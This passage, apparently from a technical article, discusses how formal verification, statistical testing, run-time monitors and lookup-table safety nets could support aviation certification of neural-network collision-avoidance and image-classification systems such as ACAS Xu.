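The proof about aircraft flying in the same direction is the obvious candidate for credit. A reviewer would start with the objective, which the proof could help to meet by showing that the network complies with a high-level requirement never to turn towards an aircraft flying alongside within 2,750 metres. But the researchers chose this encounter based on what they expected a sensible system to do. An applicant would have to trace the requirement to the needs of the aircraft, and would still need evidence for all the other requirements.

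Marabou's method passes the soundness step for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. This network, however, ends with tanh, which Marabou doesn't support, so the researchers removed it and converted limits on the turn rate into limits on tanh's input. The conversion is valid because tanh is always increasing, but the converted limit must be rounded carefully. A left turn of 2 degrees per second corresponds to an input of about −0.805, and weaker left turns correspond to higher inputs. A search for values above −0.80 would miss violations between −0.805 and −0.80. A limit of −0.81 would be conservative.

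The distance formula needs the same scrutiny, because a proof of the 2,000-metre property would have depended on it. The researchers dropped the terms containing the square of the time step. Those terms form a sum of two squares, so dropping them can only lower the predicted distance. This is conservative, although it could occasionally cause a false alarm.

The assumptions behind the formula are harder to accept. It assumes that both aircraft fly at the same speed, although the simulator allowed speeds from 50 to 70 metres per second. If the other aircraft is directly behind on the same heading, flying at 70 while the controlled aircraft flies at 50, it closes at 20 metres per second, but the formula gives a closing rate of zero. The formula also treats each turn as instantaneous. In the earlier example, with the other aircraft directly to the right and both flying at 60 metres per second,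 a real turn at 3 degrees per second would let the distance shrink by about 0.7 metres before the headings matched. A margin of a few metres could cover this delay, but the overtaking case would need an analysis that allows for different speeds.

For the successful proof, the reviewer would want the ranges of all eight inputs and evidence that the aircraft stays within those ranges. The researchers held the angle to the destination constant in each analysis because its relation to two other inputs isn't linear and Marabou accepts only linear constraints. Proofs at a few fixed angles don't cover the angles in between.

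A collision could kill everyone on board, so the network would need Level A unless other equipment prevented a wrong turn from causing one. At Level A, Marabou would have to be qualified at TQL-5 if the applicant kept all its simulations and tests, and at TQL-4 if the proof replaced some of them. The known-problem analysis would have to include Marabou's false proofs about vision transformers, but the applicant could argue that this network has none of the layers involved.

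The study reports verdicts without certificates, though Marabou's proof-producing version could probably supply them. The network has 128 ReLUs, slightly fewer than the vehicle collision network whose proofs the Imandra checker accepted. An engineer can check the counterexamples by running the network on them, so they need no certificate.

Marabou read the network from an exported file, so the last step would be to show that the flight code uses the same weights, input scaling and final tanh. The team would also need a margin for rounding error, which it could get by proving a minimum turn rate of, say, 0.1 degrees per second.

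After these steps, the proof might earn credit for one requirement over a stated range of inputs. The counterexamples would still prevent approval of the network on its own. In the flight experiment, safety also relied on a separate system that predicted the paths of both aircraft and could switch to a backup planner. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network.

### An invented tally of 1,000 regions

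A team that wanted to cover the whole input space could divide it into regions and run the verifier on each. Suppose it uses 1,000 regions and gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Verdict | Regions | Credit | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 960 | Compliance with the property in these regions, if the earlier steps succeed | Keeps the certificates and verifies the assumptions |
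| Unknown | 25 | None | Splits the regions, runs the verifier for longer or finds other evidence |
| Counterexample | 15 | None, because the network violates the property | Replays each case, then changes the network or keeps it from acting there |

The 25 unknown regions could cause disproportionate trouble because every region uses the same weights and code. The team can therefore hardly treat the regions as separate components and, by Joyce's account, can't practically test some and prove the rest. The team should agree with the authority on how to handle the unknown regions before dropping any tests.

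The team might be able to dismiss a counterexample that lies outside the operational domain, as Liu argues. Retraining may fix a real counterexample, but it changes the weights, so the 960 proofs no longer apply. If a backup takes over in the 15 regions instead, the weights don't change and the proofs still apply, but the team must then verify the backup and the switch.

Reporting that the network is 96% safe would be a mistake, because the percentage depends on how the team drew the regions. Cutting each of the 960 proved regions into ten would give 9,600 proved regions out of 9,640, or 99.6%, for the same network. The percentage also doesn't account for how often the aircraft meets each region. The 40 unproved regions might contain one encounter in a million, or nearly all the close ones.

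With good data on real encounters, the team could calculate a limit on how often the network violates the property. If one encounter in 10,000 enters an unproved region, the network violates the property in at most one encounter in 10,000, provided that the proofs hold for the code on the aircraft and the data represent future flights. The limit applies only to that property, and collisions could have other causes.

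Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, used a better measure on networks for small drones. They grouped neighbouring training points with the same correct advisory into boxes and ran Marabou on each box. If a box failed, they divided it and tried the pieces, down to a minimum size. They reported the share of the box's volume that they had proved robust. Splitting a proved box doesn't change this figure, but a share of volume isn't a probability either. They also checked only about 1% of the boxes, chosen at random, and left out the areas where the correct advisory changes.

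### Trust in the tool carries over

DO-330's tool grading works as well for a table of weights as for C code. A proof certificate is also just as useful, because checking the proof of an inequality doesn't depend on what the inequality is for.

A study of two other Boeing networks shows why both are needed. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used a verifier called Venus, which turns each question into constraints and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver. One network was too large for Venus to generate the constraints efficiently, so the researchers wrote a new encoding. An applicant would need to test that encoding again. Without a certificate from Gurobi, the applicant would also have to trust a large solver that it can't inspect.

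### The specification gap

The requirements transfer much less well to neural networks. Nobody can trace a network's weights to low-level requirements, and the properties usually verified for networks are far from the complete set of requirements that DO-333 demands in place of structural coverage.

Cordeiro and colleagues say "properties" instead of "specifications" because a specification implies a more general language for describing what a program should do. For instance, the six encounters in the Marabou study leave most of the network's behaviour unspecified even if every proof succeeds.

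Most research has concentrated on local robustness. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), this is largely because anyone can state it for an image or a text, even though it is often impractical or impossible to specify what the network should do with such inputs. The platform accepts richer properties, such as a limit on how much the outputs of two networks can differ, and translates them for existing verifiers. This makes requirements easier to express, but an engineer still has to know which requirements the network should meet.

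Local robustness can conflict with what a system should do. The second Boeing network in the Venus study predicts whether an aircraft will collide with a vehicle as it lands at an airport without a control tower. If the predicted probability exceeds 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing. Kouvaros and colleagues tested 50 safe situations and 50 that led to collisions, all of which the network had classified correctly. The network was robust in all the safe situations, for every size of change they tried. It was not robust to small changes in two of the collision situations, or to the largest changes in five.

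The researchers suggest that with the larger changes, the collision may no longer happen. If the other vehicle moves more slowly, for example, it may arrive after the aircraft has passed. The network's answer should then change, so a proof of robustness would be evidence of a fault. A network that predicted a collision every time would pass all 50 of those robustness checks.

Properties that describe one decision also leave out what happens next. The ACAS Xu collision avoidance system gives a new advisory every second. One of its standard properties is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that proving this property doesn't prove that the turn is enough to avoid a collision, or that the next advisory won't undo it.

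They worked backwards from every possible near collision, one second at a time, to see whether any began with the aircraft safely apart. They kept the search finite by analysing a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid, then replayed any failure on the original networks. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, they usually found a near collision within a minute. In one, the controlled aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

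The same method took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases to prove the rounded system safe when the controlled aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) reports that five of the 45 networks kept the aircraft safe in every scenario the researchers proposed. The two studies are consistent because a proof for selected scenarios doesn't cover the full range of positions and speeds. A reviewer should therefore ask who chose the scenarios and why.

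Irfan and colleagues found that their drone networks weren't locally robust everywhere, but an analysis over time showed that aircraft following the advisories would avoid collisions, under the researchers' assumptions about how the aircraft move. An applicant who had treated local robustness as the requirement would have rejected an acceptable network.

### Why images are harder

The larger Boeing network in the Venus study classifies objects in photographs as vehicles or people, and reports anything else as new. Its developers tuned it to balance a false alarm rate of 20% against an overall error rate of 30%. Kouvaros and colleagues picked 20 correctly classified images at random and gave Venus up to two hours for each question:

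| Largest change to any pixel value | Robust | Counterexample | No answer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs in the first row would add almost nothing to running the network once on the original photograph if the camera records 256 levels of brightness and the software scales them to between 0 and 1. Neighbouring levels would then be about 0.004 apart, so no other digital photograph would lie within 0.0001 or even 0.001 of the original, unless earlier processing creates values in between. At 0.01, which allows about two levels of change, Venus proved nothing.

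Faster verifiers would help, but they wouldn't supply the missing requirement. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a driving network that should always choose a right turn if the image indicates one. To formalize this, the method represents such images as a flat-sided region in the input space of a combined network. The verifier can check every point in that region, but not whether the region contains every real image that indicates a right turn, so an applicant would need other evidence that the formal requirement is conservative.

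### Positions on how far proof can go

Cofer is the most optimistic. He thinks applicants can make progress now with simple networks, even at Level A, if the inputs are a few sensor readings with known limits. They would also need a full process for controlling the data and training, and a justification that the network has no unintended behaviour. He accepts formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing as that justification. At Level D, he would treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. He doesn't think complex vision networks can meet the objectives yet.

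The Marabou study gives his position some support, because the tool found faults in a network that had already flown. However, a proof can be the main evidence only if the property it proves covers most of what could go wrong, and proving that aircraft don't turn towards each other in one encounter covers far less than that.

A more cautious position is to treat formal proof as one part of a larger argument. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* proposes patterns for such arguments, based on the draft work of the SAE and EUROCAE committee, and applies them to ACAS Xu. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* presents an argument with 120 elements for a related design. Formal verification supports the part about robustness, while simulations compare the complete system with the one it replaces. This approach fits DO-178C, which already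 uses several checks that can catch one another's mistakes. It also makes it easier to see which claims no proof supports, although a weak step can go unnoticed in a long argument.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, would rely mainly on statistics. For vision-based landing, they consider formal verifiers too slow and too limited in the networks they accept. Their method treats the network as a black box and estimates how often it fails across its operational domain. In their example, a runway detector may miss the runway on at most one approach in 10,000.

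A team testing random landing approaches would need about 30,000 without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. For a limit of one failure in a billion, it would need about three billion. Durand and colleagues reduce the number of simulations with a statistical method that chooses informative test cases and fits a simpler model to the results. Their estimate therefore depends on that model, the simulator and the assumed mix of weather, runways and lighting. They also acknowledge that EASA doesn't consider a failure probability sufficient on its own.

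Bak and Tran showed how testing can miss a rare problem. They took networks they already knew to be unsafe and simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch found about 17 near collisions. When their altitudes were converging, a batch found 0.07 on average, so if the failures are independent, about 93% of batches would find none. Statistics is still the only one of these approaches that directly addresses a requirement such as "detect 99% of signs". For vision, it will probably have to provide most of the evidence until somebody can write better requirements.

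The remaining option is to accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and protect the system from its errors. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes monitors that detect unsafe behaviour and switch to a safe alternative. The company uses formal methods on the monitors and the switching mechanism, where the conventional rules apply, and the network can remain a black box. This works only if the monitor can recognise danger in time and a safe alternative exists.

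A safety net for ACAS Xu goes further because it can correct every known error. ACAS Xu started as a huge lookup table of advisories, and researchers trained networks to reproduce it in much less memory. The table is therefore a complete specification, which other networks lack. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes running the network at every point in the table and storing the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the software looks for a stored correction before it uses the network.

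The researchers built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of the system:

| | Horizontal advisories | Vertical advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

For comparison, they estimate that the full table needs at least 4,096 MiB of memory. With the corrections, the combined system gives the right advisory at every point. The researchers argue that this satisfies several of EASA's objectives, including verifying the trained network against its requirements and showing that it generalises.

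This check doesn't need a neural network verifier. It also avoids the rounding problem if the team runs the final code on the same type of computer as the aircraft uses. At the speed the researchers measured on a workstation, checking all 36 million points of the vertical system would take about half an hour. A computer a hundred times slower would need about two days.

However, the guarantee holds only at the points in the table. The software rounds every real situation to the nearest point, and in the horizontal system the bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The original system instead blends the values of neighbouring points. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* covers the gaps by verifying whole boxes between the points, first with the fast tool DeepPoly and then with slower, complete solvers on whatever remains.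 If the table gives different advisories at the corners of a box, the method accepts any of them. Verifying boxes makes verifiers useful again, but they must then be qualified, and rounding in the arithmetic must be allowed for.

Size could also be a problem. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, about 1,000 feet per second. The researchers estimate that a similar grid for the real system would have about 1.2 billion points per network. If the networks still got 0.35% of those points wrong, each network would need about 4.2 million stored corrections, compared with fewer than 200 now.

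The table itself could also be wrong, and the safety net would then preserve the error. Standards bodies have already examined the logic of ACAS Xu, so an applicant can argue that matching it is enough. The runway-sign detector and Boeing's image classifier have no such table, and nobody could list the correct answer for every possible photograph.
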